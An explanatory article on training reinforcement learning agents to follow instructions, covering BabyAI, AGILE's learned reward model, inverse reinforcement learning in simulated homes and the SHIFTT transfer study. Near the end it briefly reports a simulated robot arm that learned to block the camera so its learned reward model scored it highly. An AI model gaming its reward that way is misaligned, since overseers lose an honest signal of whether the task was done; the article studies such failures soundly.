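# From formal-language benchmarks to natural-language instructions: what separates them for reinforcement learning agents

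## Instructions a program can check and instructions people give

In reinforcement learning, instruction following is the problem of training an agent to carry out a request given as a sentence. The agent may be a marker on a grid, a character in a video game or a robot arm. An early program that followed instructions, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU from the early 1970s, took typed English commands about a simulated table of blocks, turned each one into a logical form and applied hand-written rules to act on it. Over the past decade, researchers have mostly replaced such rules with neural networks that learn the connection between words and actions by trial and error.

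An agent that learns to follow instructions by trial and error needs a great many instructions and a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. In most studies, one program writes the instructions and another checks the state of the simulated world to decide whether the agent obeyed. People, however, choose their own words, make mistakes and leave things out, and a real kitchen has no list of object positions for a program to check. An agent can therefore do very well in the programmed setting and still be of little use to a person who talks to it. The size of this gap depends on several separate factors, which the literature often groups together as "natural language".

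### Basic terms

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it gets an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as turning left. The policy is the part of the agent that picks the action. In instruction following, the policy uses both the instruction and the observation. An episode is one attempt, which begins from a starting arrangement of the world and ends in success, in failure or when time runs out.

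A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many episodes to raise the expected total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard total, which is equivalent to r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded behaviour, usually a person's, and uses no reward. Agents trained either way are usually scored by success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completes its instruction in time.

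Computing the reward and the success rate requires a way to tell whether the agent completed the instruction. When hand-written code does this by reading the state of the world or the screen, the agent is learning from a programmed reward.

### One request in three forms

A formal-language instruction is an expression in an artificial grammar whose meaning a program can compute exactly. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) uses such expressions for a grid of coloured blocks. For example, `NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))` means that the agent should get a red circle directly above a blue square. The notation could easily be extended to other requests, such as putting a mug on a tray.

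A template instruction looks like English, but a program makes it by filling slots in a fixed pattern, here "Put a X on the Y". A natural instruction is one that a person words freely. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) collected real examples for the mug in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. They showed people a simulated room and had them type the request themselves, to test agents that had trained on templates.

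| Form | A request for a mug on a tray |
|---|---|
| Formal-language instruction | `On(Shape('mug', SCENE), Shape('tray', SCENE))` |
| Template instruction | Put a mug on the tray |
| Natural instructions | put the coffee mug in the box |
| | Keep the cup in atub |
| | place mug in the basket |
| | place the mug in a container |

The expression and the template sentence differ only in form, and a short program could convert either into the other. The four typed versions differ in content as well, and none of them contains the word "tray". The annotators took the white object for a box, a tub, a basket or some sort of container, so they wrote "in" where the template has "on". Taken literally, these are requests to put the mug inside an object that is not in the room.

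People also use more varied words than templates do. Across the whole placing task, the templates used 19 different words and the annotators used 180. In a companion task, where the agent had to find a named object, the templates used 82 and the annotators 557. Some of the extra words are synonyms and some are errors. One annotator left out a space ("atub"), and another called a toy train a tractor. A correctly spelled request can still be ambiguous. Hill and colleagues also had people play the agent's part, and some of them failed on requests like "Put a toy on the bed" because anything in the room could pass for a toy.

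Unstated assumptions are harder to count. Someone who asks for a mug on a tray presumably wants it upright and doesn't want the agent to sweep the plates onto the floor to make room. The template sentence also omits these preferences, but the omission does no harm there because the scoring code checks only whether the mug has come to rest on the tray.

### BabyAI, a synthetic benchmark in detail

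In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure how much teaching an agent needs before it understands instructions, with the long-term aim of having a human do the teaching. Their agent moves about a flat grid of rooms that hold balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. Its seven actions are turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and "done". At each step it receives three whole numbers, rather than a picture, for each square in the 7 × 7 block in front of it. The numbers give the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked.

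The instructions come from a grammar called Baby Language, which contains 2.48 × 10¹⁹ of them. Deriving that number shows what kind of variety it measures. A description of an object has an article ("a" or "the"), one of six colours or none, a type, and one of four locations ("on your left", "on your right", "in front of you" or "behind you") or none. That makes 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each of the four types, or 280 in all. A clause can tell the agent to go to any object (280 clauses), pick up anything except a door (210), open a door (70), or put a movable object next to any object (210 × 280 = 58,800), for a total of 59,360 clauses. A clause may stand alone or join another with "and", which gives about 3.52 billion combinations. Two of these combinations may then be joined with "then" or "after you", which gives 2 × (3.52 billion)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions.

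All of this uses 31 different words, and about 96 per cent of the instructions consist of four "put … next to" clauses. An agent that has learned the words and the handful of rules will never meet a new word or rule. Human language, by contrast, has what Luketina and colleagues call a long tail. A few words are very common and most are rare, so a listener keeps meeting words they have seldom or never met before.

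Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues divide the benchmark into 19 levels. Each level is a distribution over missions, where a mission is an instruction paired with a starting state, and requires some subset of 13 competencies, such as navigating a maze or understanding "pick up". The easiest level, GoToObj, puts a single object in a single room, so an agent can solve it without understanding the instruction. GoToLocal adds distracting objects, which make the instruction matter. BossLevel takes place in a 3 × 3 maze of rooms and requires all 13 competencies, including working out that a locked door needs a key of the same colour when the instruction doesn't mention a key.

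In BabyAI, a program called the verifier decides whether the agent has succeeded. It accepts any red door for "go to a red door". Tasks joined by "and" can be done in either order, while "then" and "after you" fix the order. Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n is the number of steps taken and n_max is the mission's step limit. An agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55, one that finishes on the last step gets 0.1, and one that fails gets nothing, even if it came close. Some instructions leave out steps needed to reach the goal, such as finding a key or clearing a blocked doorway, but they always state the goal completely, which is why the verifier can check it.

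A bot replaces the human teacher. It is a hand-written expert that can solve missions at every level. It receives the instruction as a ready-made tree, so it doesn't need to read the sentence. It keeps a stack of subgoals (open this door, explore, go next to that box), adds new ones when something is in the way, and plans using only the squares it has already uncovered. An experimenter can get any number of demonstrations from it, or advice in the middle of an episode.

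Agents needed roughly 50,000 to 62,000 bot demonstrations with imitation learning, or 261,000 to 334,000 episodes with reinforcement learning, to reach 99 per cent success on GoToRedBall, where the agent walks to a red ball among other objects in one room. Reaching the same rate on PutNextLocal, where the agent moves one object next to another in a single room, took 2.2 to 2.7 million reinforcement learning episodes. On BossLevel, an agent trained to imitate a million demonstrations succeeded 77 per cent of the time. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could do the teaching.

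The researchers used an artificial language because having people write two million instructions was impractical. A grammar also allowed them "to fully control the semantics of an instruction" and to generate as much data as they liked. They used a grid because measuring how much data an agent needs means training it repeatedly with different amounts, and the grid runs at more than 3,000 frames per second on a laptop. A 3D world would have needed far more computing. Even on the grid, the reported experiments occupied 20 to 50 graphics processors for two weeks.

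This convenience has kept BabyAI in use. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) presents a public library of recorded data for reinforcement learning, in which 170 of the 338 datasets are BabyAI data from an expert bot. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page describes a test of language models that includes five BabyAI tasks. The test turns the grid into sentences such as "You see a closed door leading north" and scores each attempt 0 or 100. Researchers also test new training methods on BabyAI. *DAIL* (2025) reports 81.7 per cent success on BabyAI tasks outside the training distribution. On the ones that involve putting one object next to another, it reports 49.1 per cent, compared with 27.6 for the best competing method. That is a real gain at recombining known instructions, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would handle a person's phrasing. The label "natural language" can hide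 this limitation. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) tests its method on seven BabyAI environments and describes their tasks as specified "in natural language", though a grammar generated every sentence.

### The same arrangement in three dimensions

BabyAI's flat grid is its most visibly artificial feature. A year earlier, *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017) had already placed an agent in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator, where it saw only the pixels of a first-person view. The instructions followed patterns such as "pick the X", "pick the X next to the Y object" and "pick the X in the Y room", filled in from word lists that included 40 shapes and 13 colours. Code with access to the identity of the correct object gave the reward.

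Pixel input made learning much harder in the 3D study. The agent did not learn from the reward alone and needed auxiliary objectives, which are extra prediction tasks that give the network something to learn from while rewards are rare. In one of them, which Bahdanau and colleagues later borrowed, the network replays the moments before a reward and predicts whether that reward was positive. Although the 3D view was more lifelike than BabyAI's grid, the instructions were simpler, and the agent could walk around but not rearrange the objects.

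Eight years later, Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025) used much the same arrangement in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*. They built 3D rooms in the Unity game engine to test whether agents can learn determiners ("few", "those") and prepositions ("above", "among"). Each room contains four candidate targets, and the agent has to walk to the one that fits the instruction. The reward is +10 for the right target, −3 for a wrong one, −1 for hitting a wall and −10 for running out of time after 500 steps.

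Code can assign these rewards only if every word has an exact meaning. "Few" therefore means two or three objects, "some" four to six and "many" seven to nine, while "this" and "these" refer to whatever is closer to the figure of a man in the room. Lin and colleagues call the instructions natural language, but the network receives each word as a one-hot vector rather than as text. This vector is a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the word, so "few yellow cubes" becomes three rows. A user can't ask this agent for "a couple of yellow cubes", because the vector has no position for "couple".

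Within those limits, the study shows that agents can follow new combinations of familiar words. The determiner rooms have 200 possible instructions, the preposition rooms 6,000 and the rooms that combine the two 160,000. Lin and colleagues held out certain combinations of words from training, and agents that had reached 80 per cent success in training scored 76 to 79 per cent on them. An agent that faced all eight prepositions from the start had not learned them after 3.5 million episodes. Its success rate stayed at 24.8 per cent, about what guessing among four targets would give. Agents that started with two prepositions, then moved to four and then eight, learned all eight in 2.18 million episodes. An agent trained on prepositions in these stages reached 53 per cent in the combined rooms after another 100,000 episodes. The rooms contain only simple solids and no obstacles, and Lin and colleagues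 doubt that the skills would carry over to realistic objects or harder routes.

### Why the language and the reward come as a pair

The cost of data is one reason to keep the language small, and the reward is another. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that to reward an agent for following instructions, the designer has to write "a full interpreter of the instruction language". If Γ(c) is the set of all world states that satisfy instruction c, a programmed reward tests whether the current state belongs to Γ(c), and it has to work for every c the agent might receive. For the red circle and the blue square, the code finds every red circle and every blue square on the grid and checks whether any of the circles is in the cell directly above one of the squares.

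Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left. They chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the adjacent cell. Defining "few" as two or three is the same kind of choice. The designer must make another for each new word, and the agent learns the chosen definition, which may or may not match what a speaker has in mind.

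Bahdanau and colleagues' harder example is "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere on the grid, in any orientation, and irrelevant blue blocks may be present. Writing code that recognizes every correct arrangement is laborious but possible. For unrestricted language, which can be ambiguous and incomplete, they argue that writing the interpreter would mean solving fundamental problems of language understanding. This would be circular, since the reward code would already contain the understanding that training was supposed to produce. The code would also need access to the exact state of the world, which is available in a simulator but not in a house.

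Experimenters can loosen the connection in two ways. They can fix the goal first and then collect people's wordings for it, as Hill and colleagues did for their tests. The code then checks the goal without parsing the sentence. This works only for goals that code can check, and the agent is held to the experimenter's goal even when the annotator has described something else. Experimenters can also replace the code with a reward model, a trained network that estimates from observations how well the agent has carried out an instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues trained one from examples of finished tasks. This learned reward needs no interpreter, but a reward model can make mistakes that BabyAI's verifier cannot, including false positives, where it scores a failed attempt as a success.

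### Five differences from realistic settings

A study can make one part of the problem realistic and leave the rest artificial, as the move from the grid to 3D rooms did. There are five parts to distinguish, and calling a whole benchmark "realistic" or "synthetic" hides which of them changed.

- Wording is the difference between sentences that a generator produces and sentences that people choose, with their synonyms, slips and omissions. It has to be settled separately for training and for testing, since an agent may learn from templates and face people only at the end.
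- In a synthetic benchmark, the code that computes the reward also defines success, and nothing outside that code counts. In a realistic setting success is what the speaker wanted, which the speaker may have stated only in part and which someone has to judge from what they can see.
- Perception concerns what reaches the policy, from BabyAI's table of object types and colours through a rendered image to a camera's view of a cluttered room. As it gets harder, an agent can fail a request whose words it has handled correctly, simply because it took the bus for a car.
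- Motor control is the distance between choosing an action and getting its effect. Picking up a ball in BabyAI takes one action once the agent faces it, whereas a robot has to steer its joints into a grip that may slip.
- Exchange with the speaker covers everything after the opening request: questions, corrections, changes of mind. In BabyAI and the 3D rooms the instruction arrives complete, and the agent has no means of asking which toy the person meant.

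## AGILE: learning the reward from examples in a grid world

AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), which Bahdanau and colleagues published in 2018, changes one of these five parts, the definition of success, and leaves the rest artificial. Its agents follow formal-language instructions on a small grid of coloured blocks, and their reward comes from a model trained on pictures of finished tasks.

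The grid world, GridLU, has 5 × 5 cells with a wall around them. Its blocks come in three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and three colours (red, blue, green). The agent moves up, down, left or right like a cursor, and can pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. It can't enter an occupied cell while carrying a block. The networks receive the whole grid as a colour image of 56 × 56 pixels.

### Two networks and two objectives

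AGILE trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. Both take the image and the instruction as input. The reward model estimates the probability that the image shows a goal state, meaning one that satisfies the instruction.

The reward model learns from positive and negative examples. The positives are a fixed set of instructions, each paired with an image of a goal state. These images show only the finished arrangement and not the moves that led to it, so the person who supplies them doesn't need to know how to operate the agent. The negatives are states that the agent itself has recently visited, each paired with the instruction it was following. If D(c, s) is the reward model's output for instruction c and state s, training minimises

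L = average over the agent's states of −log(1 − D(c, s)) + average over the goal examples of −log D(c, s).

Each term penalises confident mistakes. An output of 0.9 costs 0.11 on a goal example but 2.30 on one of the agent's states.

The policy is trained with the usual reinforcement learning objective (with γ = 0.99) plus a small bonus for varied actions. AGILE changes only where the reward comes from. At each step the agent receives 1 if D(c, s) is greater than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 30 steps, so the agent gets the most reward by reaching the goal early and staying there. An episode counts as a success if its last state is a goal state.

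Bahdanau and colleagues adapted this scheme from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for behaviour that looks like the expert's. AGILE adds the instruction as an input, so that one agent can learn many tasks, and its reward model takes states as input, without actions.

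### One instruction, step by step

The earlier example of a red circle directly above a blue square is written as `NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))`. The program that sets up the episode puts a red circle, a blue square and one random extra block in random cells.

In most experiments, both networks are neural module networks, which have one small module for each word and connect the modules as the instruction nests its words. Here the `circle` and `square` modules process the image and pass their outputs to the `red` and `blue` modules respectively. The `NorthFrom` module combines the two results, and a final layer turns its output into an action (in the policy) or a probability (in the reward model). Twelve modules cover the whole language: three colours, three shapes, five relations and the agent itself.

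Suppose the agent drops the red circle two cells above the blue square. A well-trained reward model might output 0.1, and the agent gets no reward. If the agent then moves the circle down one cell, the output might rise to 0.9, and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every remaining step. A programmed reward has the rule that "north" means the adjacent cell written into its code, but AGILE's reward model has to learn the rule from examples in which the circle is always directly above the square.

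### Why a competent agent spoils the negative examples

At the start of training, the agent almost never carries out its instruction, so almost all its states are failures. As it improves, more of them are goal states, but the loss still treats them all as failures. The reward model is then trained on the same kind of picture labelled as a success in one batch and as a failure in the next.

A short calculation shows the damage. For a given instruction, the loss is lowest when

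D(c, s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + p₋(s)),

where p₊(s) is how often state s occurs among the goal examples and p₋(s) how often it occurs among the agent's states. With an incompetent agent, p₋ is close to 0 for every goal state and D is close to 1. Now suppose that the agent spends three quarters of its time in goal states, spread over them just as the examples are. Then p₋ = 0.75p₊ and D = 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57, barely above the threshold. If the agent prefers one particular arrangement and produces it more often than it occurs in the examples, D drops below 0.5, and a correct result earns nothing. The policy then gets worse.

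AGILE's remedy is a setting called the anticipated negative rate, ρ. Before each update, the training program ranks a sample of the agent's states by their current score, discards the highest-scoring ones as probable successes and keeps the lowest-scoring share ρ as negatives. With ρ at 25 per cent, it drops the 750 highest-scoring of 1,000 states and trains on the other 250. Discarding so many makes sense for a competent agent, because one that finishes in 8 steps and then stays put spends nearly three quarters of its 30 steps in a goal state.

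A rate of 25 per cent worked best. With higher rates the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. If the rate is too low, the training program discards near misses, such as the circle two cells above the square, and the reward model produces more false positives. At 25 per cent the reward model's output matched the programmed reward up to 99.5 per cent of the time.

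The best rate depends on the task, and finding it requires an independent measure of success. For spatial relations, Bahdanau and colleagues could use the programmed reward they had written for comparison. A real application of AGILE would have no such reward.

Later work looked for a more principled repair. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the mixture are successes, then

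(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all the agent's states − η × loss on successes,

where each loss is the average penalty for labelling those states as failures. The expert's examples stand in for the successes, so the reward model can learn about failures without anyone identifying them one by one. But η should rise as the agent improves, and Xu and Denil set it to a fixed value by hand, so they too have to guess how often the agent succeeds.

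Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much mislabelled successes matter in BabyAI. A GAIL agent trained on about 3,900 demonstrations of putting one object next to another succeeded 26.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the true reward only to remove successful episodes from the negatives, the agent succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time. They then replaced the true reward by making negatives from the agent's episodes paired with a different instruction, since an episode that ends at a green ball is a failure at "go to the yellow key". Together with a second network that learned to recognise unfinished episodes, this raised the success rate to 98.2 per cent.

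Swapping instructions is safe when they come from a grammar, because two different sentences rarely ask for the same thing. It is riskier when people use their own words. Two people used "Place mug in the basket" and "put the coffee mug in the box" to ask for the same result, so pairing an episode of one with the other would produce another false failure.

### Spatial relations: 990 instructions

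The first test of AGILE, GridLU-Relations, uses five relations: north of, south of, east of, west of, and in the same location as. An object can be described by shape (3 ways), by colour (3) or by both (9), which makes 15 descriptions. There are 5 × 15 × 2 = 150 instructions that place the agent relative to an object, because the agent can be either argument of the relation. Another 4 × 15 × 14 = 840 instructions place one block next to another, for a total of 990.

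AGILE reached 99.5 per cent success. For comparison, Bahdanau and colleagues trained agents on the programmed reward with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The plain version learned more slowly than AGILE. The best version, which also had to predict rewards as an auxiliary task, reached 99.9 per cent. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that AGILE learned faster than the plain version because its reward model made mistakes early in training. In the first 20 million steps, 20 to 50 per cent of the rewards were false positives, which may have given the agent easier rewards to learn from before the reward model became stricter.

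The reward model needed many examples. AGILE reached 60 per cent with 8,000 goal states, about eight per instruction, but its best performance took about 130,000, or 130 per instruction. A program can generate that many in moments, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 360 hours, even though the language has only a dozen content words.

To test generalisation, the researchers held out 10 per cent of the instructions. The agent did as well on these as on the ones it had trained on, so it had learned more than a list of 990 separate tasks. But the test covered only new combinations of known words, since every word in the held-out instructions also appeared in training, and the module network was given the grammatical structure. Every instruction in the language also has a twin with the same meaning, as "The agent is east of the square" has in "the square is west of the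 agent". If the held-out tenth was a random sample, about nine in ten of its instructions had a twin in the training set.

Instructions written by people can contain words the agent has never seen. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) tested both new words and new combinations of familiar words in a simple 2D world, using template instructions such as "grasp red tree". Its agent also learned a reward model alongside its policy. Both networks handled "red tree" when "red" and "tree" had each occurred in training but never together. Both did badly when the researchers removed the word "flower" from training and then asked for a red flower, even though "red" was familiar and could have singled out the object.

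Bahdanau and colleagues also replaced the module network with one that doesn't need the grammar. It reads the instruction one token at a time with an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, and uses the result to adjust how the image is processed. This version reached 97.5 per cent, which they took as a sign that AGILE could work with natural language. It does remove the need for a parse, which nobody can reliably supply for everything people type. But the tokens were still `NorthFrom`, `red` and `circle`, always in an order the grammar allowed, and the network had trained on all 990 instructions. It had no way to connect "on top of" with `NorthFrom`, or "ball" with `circle`. The held-out test used the module network, so it doesn't show that the LSTM version could handle even new combinations of these tokens.

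### Building shapes without a reward program

AGILE is meant for tasks whose reward is hard to program, but the rewards for the spatial relations in the first test were easy to program. The second test, GridLU-Arrangements, is closer to the intended use. The agent must build one of nine arrangements from four blocks, such as a square, a line, a "snake" or a connected group. Each instruction specifies an arrangement and either one of three colours or no colour, which makes 9 × 4 = 36 instructions.

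A small set of instructions can have many correct outcomes. With four irrelevant blocks present, a 2 × 2 square can be in any of 16 places and 3 colours. The agent can be in any of 25 cells, and the irrelevant blocks can fill the remaining 21 cells in 5,985 ways, in either of 2 colours. That gives about 14.4 million goal states for the square and about 390 million for all nine arrangements. The reward model trained on 100,000 of them, or roughly one in 3,900.

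Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function for this task. They trained ten pairs of policy and reward model, kept the pair whose policy earned the most learned reward, and judged the final grids of 200 episodes by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58 per cent of them. The rate was 92 per cent in the half of the task with only the four needed blocks, and 24 per cent in the half with four extra blocks of another colour. In the failed episodes, the agent usually started on the correct shape, but the other blocks got in its way and it couldn't recover. This suggests that the agent had more trouble with moving blocks in a crowded grid than with the meaning of "snake".

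This is AGILE's best evidence that a reward model can learn a loosely defined concept from examples. A program generated the examples by shifting, rotating, mirroring and recolouring a stored pattern. The designers therefore still needed an exact definition of a snake, but only to draw one, which is easier than writing code to recognise one among irrelevant blocks. They suggest that in a real application people could label images instead. The labels would reflect what people mean by a word, including their disagreements about it, which are absent from GridLU-Arrangements.

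### Knowing what to do and knowing how to do it

The reward model learns what an instruction requires, and the policy learns how to carry it out. Bahdanau and colleagues expected the first kind of knowledge to transfer to new situations better than the second. If they are right, a reward model trained in one environment could be used to train a policy in another without new examples.

They tested this by making red squares immovable after training. Almost every instruction could still be carried out, for example by bringing the other block to the red square, but success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then froze the reward model and used it to continue training the policy in the changed world, which raised success to 69.3 per cent.

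This supports the claim, but the test favours the reward model. Fixing a block in place changes which moves work but not how the goal looks, so the reward model had nothing new to recognise. A harder test would also change the goal's appearance.

Colas and colleagues found a similar effect with a change in the rules. Their agents learned to make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but never received a description of a growing plant. Plants in this world grow only with water, yet when first asked to grow one, the agents brought food as often as water. Their reward model, however, gave a reward only when the plant had grown, and as the agents practiced on goals they set themselves, they brought water more often.

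The claim matters beyond language. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward from human feedback and then training an agent on it, as a general way to get agents to do what their users intend. The proposal cites AGILE, which Jan Leike also worked on, as an early prototype. The proposal assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If so, people could train agents to do things they can't do themselves but can judge.

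### Learned rewards in simulated homes

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *From Language to Goals* at the same time as AGILE, and gave the claim a harder test by moving the agent to new houses. The agent moves through simulated homes and follows commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" or "move vase to living room". Fu and colleagues describe the commands as free-form natural language, but they are template instructions that a preset grammar produced from two patterns, "go to X" and "move X to Y". The agent's view is also simplified to four small images, one for each compass direction, in which every pixel already has a label such as "bed" or "cup".

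Their method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. It assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to take a route the higher its total reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the current reward.
2. Compare how often that policy and the demonstrator visit each place and take each action there.
3. Raise the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy, and lower it where the policy goes more often.

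The first step, finding the best policy, normally requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Fu and colleagues avoided this by dividing each house into grid squares and giving the training program a complete map, from which it could calculate that policy exactly. Once trained, the reward model needs only the images and the command.

The experiment had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with ten demonstrations for each training task. Fu and colleagues held out 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in houses seen in training, and 173 tasks in new houses. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Planner" means a program with a full map of the house computed the best route for the given reward. "Ordinary learner" means an agent without a map learned by trial and error, using DQN, a standard algorithm.

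| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the true reward, planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward model trained on demonstrations, planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| GAIL, planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Policy trained to copy the best actions | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Reward model trained on the true reward, ordinary learner | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
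| Reward model trained on demonstrations, ordinary learner | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

In new houses, the reward learned from demonstrations kept more than half of its training success, while the copied policy kept about a fifth. Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards transfer better than policies. But the comparison is uneven, because the copied policy had to act in an unfamiliar house straight away, whereas the learned reward was paired with a planner that already had the floor plan. When an ordinary learner replaced the planner, the learned reward did no better in new houses than the copied policy (8.0 against 8.5 per cent).

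There seem to be two separate problems. The first is exploration. An agent that wanders at random hardly ever reaches the goal, so the ordinary learner did just as badly with the reward model trained on the true reward. The second is the quality of the learned reward. When Fu and colleagues added hints that guided the agent towards the goal, success in new houses rose to 57.5 per cent with the reward trained on the true reward, but only to 14.9 per cent with the one trained on demonstrations. The reward trained on demonstrations was noisy, and a learner can get stuck on its small false peaks, though a planner can ignore them. It also produced a type of false positive in which the agent was rewarded for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

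AGILE's low score in the table is due more to exploration than to its reward model. Fu and colleagues trained it with the ordinary learner, and it never solved a task that involved moving an object. GAIL, a closely related method, matched their own method on the training tasks once it had a planner. AGILE's near-perfect results on a 5 × 5 grid therefore depended partly on how easily an agent can reach a goal by chance on a grid that small.

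More recent work eases the exploration problem by rewarding partial progress. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to estimate how far a robot has got with an instruction, using about five demonstrations per task and a large collection of other robot data. It creates examples of failure by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it. This also avoids AGILE's problem of training the reward model on the agent's own successes as if they were failures.

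On eight unseen tasks with a simulated arm, a policy that continued training on this reward reached 79 per cent success. Success stayed near zero without the extra training, and also when the only reward was a bonus for finishing. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent. One of these tasks was an instruction with unfamiliar wording, "put the fruit-colored object in the box". These results are the strongest evidence here that a learned reward can teach a policy something new, though a person still watched the robot and signalled each success. It is less clear how far such rewards can be trusted elsewhere, since *RoboReward* (2026) reports that the accuracy of current reward models still varies widely between robots and scenes.

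### From the grid to a first-person view

Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge "a large gap" between their tasks and real situations, and call their results a first step. They name two obstacles to using AGILE with first-person vision in a 3D world. The example images may show the scene from a different viewpoint than the agent's camera, and the agent's body may appear in the camera's view.

Both obstacles are serious because of how AGILE learns. A robot learning to put a mug on a tray, for example, might be given goal examples that people photographed while standing at the table. The robot's camera sits lower, and its gripper is often in the picture. The reward model has to separate the photographs from the robot's images, and the easiest way is to detect the gripper. It could then reject every attempt, including successful ones, without learning anything about mugs or trays. Bahdanau and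 colleagues suggested adapting methods for third-person imitation, which train a network to ignore such differences. Fu and colleagues did not face either obstacle, because a planner produced their demonstrations from the agent's own viewpoint and no body was visible.

Xu and Denil saw a milder form of the problem with a simulated robot arm. As the arm got better at lifting an object, the GAIL network still recognised the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected others of the same task, because it had learned incidental details of the training recordings.

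A first-person view can also hide information needed to judge success. In GridLU, one image shows everything that matters, so a single state is enough. In BabyAI, the agent sees only part of the room, so Żołna and colleagues had to give their reward model a memory. For example, "Pick up a box in front of you" refers to where the agent stood at the start, which the last observation doesn't show.

In another of Xu and Denil's experiments, the arm was supposed to learn to stack a red cube on a blue one, using a reward model trained on scored examples. Instead, it learned to block the camera's view of all the objects, and the reward model gave it a high score.

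Neither AGILE nor the experiments in simulated homes tested instructions written by people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) later learned a reward and a policy from human-written route directions.

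## SHIFTT: from template sentences to human wording in a 3D room

SHIFTT (Simulation-to-Human Instruction Following via Transfer from Text) keeps the programmed reward that AGILE replaced, but makes the wording of the instructions realistic. Hill and colleagues trained their agents only on template instructions, such as "Put a mug on the tray", then tested them on requests that people had typed. Most of the agents' information about words outside the templates had to come from BERT, a language model Google had trained on a large body of ordinary text.

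People can't write enough instructions to train such an agent, but they have already written a lot of text for other purposes. Luketina and colleagues argued in 2019 that instruction-following agents should use that text.

### ACTRCE, a forerunner

In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried a small version of the idea in rooms from the video game Doom. Their agent had a first-person view, could turn left or right or move forward, and followed template instructions such as "Go to the green torch". An episode ended when the agent reached any object.

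Most of the paper is about learning from failure. If the agent was told to go to the armor but reached a blue torch, a program that read the game's state stored a second copy of the episode with the instruction "Go to the blue torch" and a reward of 1. In the seven-object setting, agents trained this way reached 80 per cent success, compared with 8 per cent or less without the relabelled copies.

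One version of the agent processed its instructions with InferLite, a sentence encoder trained on text and kept fixed during reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues tested it by replacing one word in each instruction with a synonym absent from training, such as "crimson" for "red" or "column" for "pillar". The success rate on the training instructions fell from 80 to 66 per cent. On held-out instructions with a synonym, it was 62 per cent. Some of the replacements are only loose synonyms ("teal" for "blue", "shield" for "armor"), which may account for part of the drop. An encoder that learned its words only from the game would have had no basis to connect "crimson" with "red".

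### The room and the two tasks

The SHIFTT room measures 4 by 4 metres and contains 3D models of everyday objects from ShapeNet, a public collection. The agent receives a 96 × 72 pixel image and chooses among 26 actions, including walking, looking around, gripping, and turning or pushing a held object. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera, so the simulator highlights objects within reach and draws a vertical line down from whatever the agent is holding.

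In the finding task, the room holds two objects and the instruction has the form "Find a X". The agent earns a reward of 1 for lifting X more than a metre off the ground and holding it there for five time steps. Lifting the other object ends the episode with no reward, so an agent that lifts at random succeeds half the time. There are 80 object names, each with at least 12 different models, so the agent has to learn what chairs have in common rather than memorise one chair.

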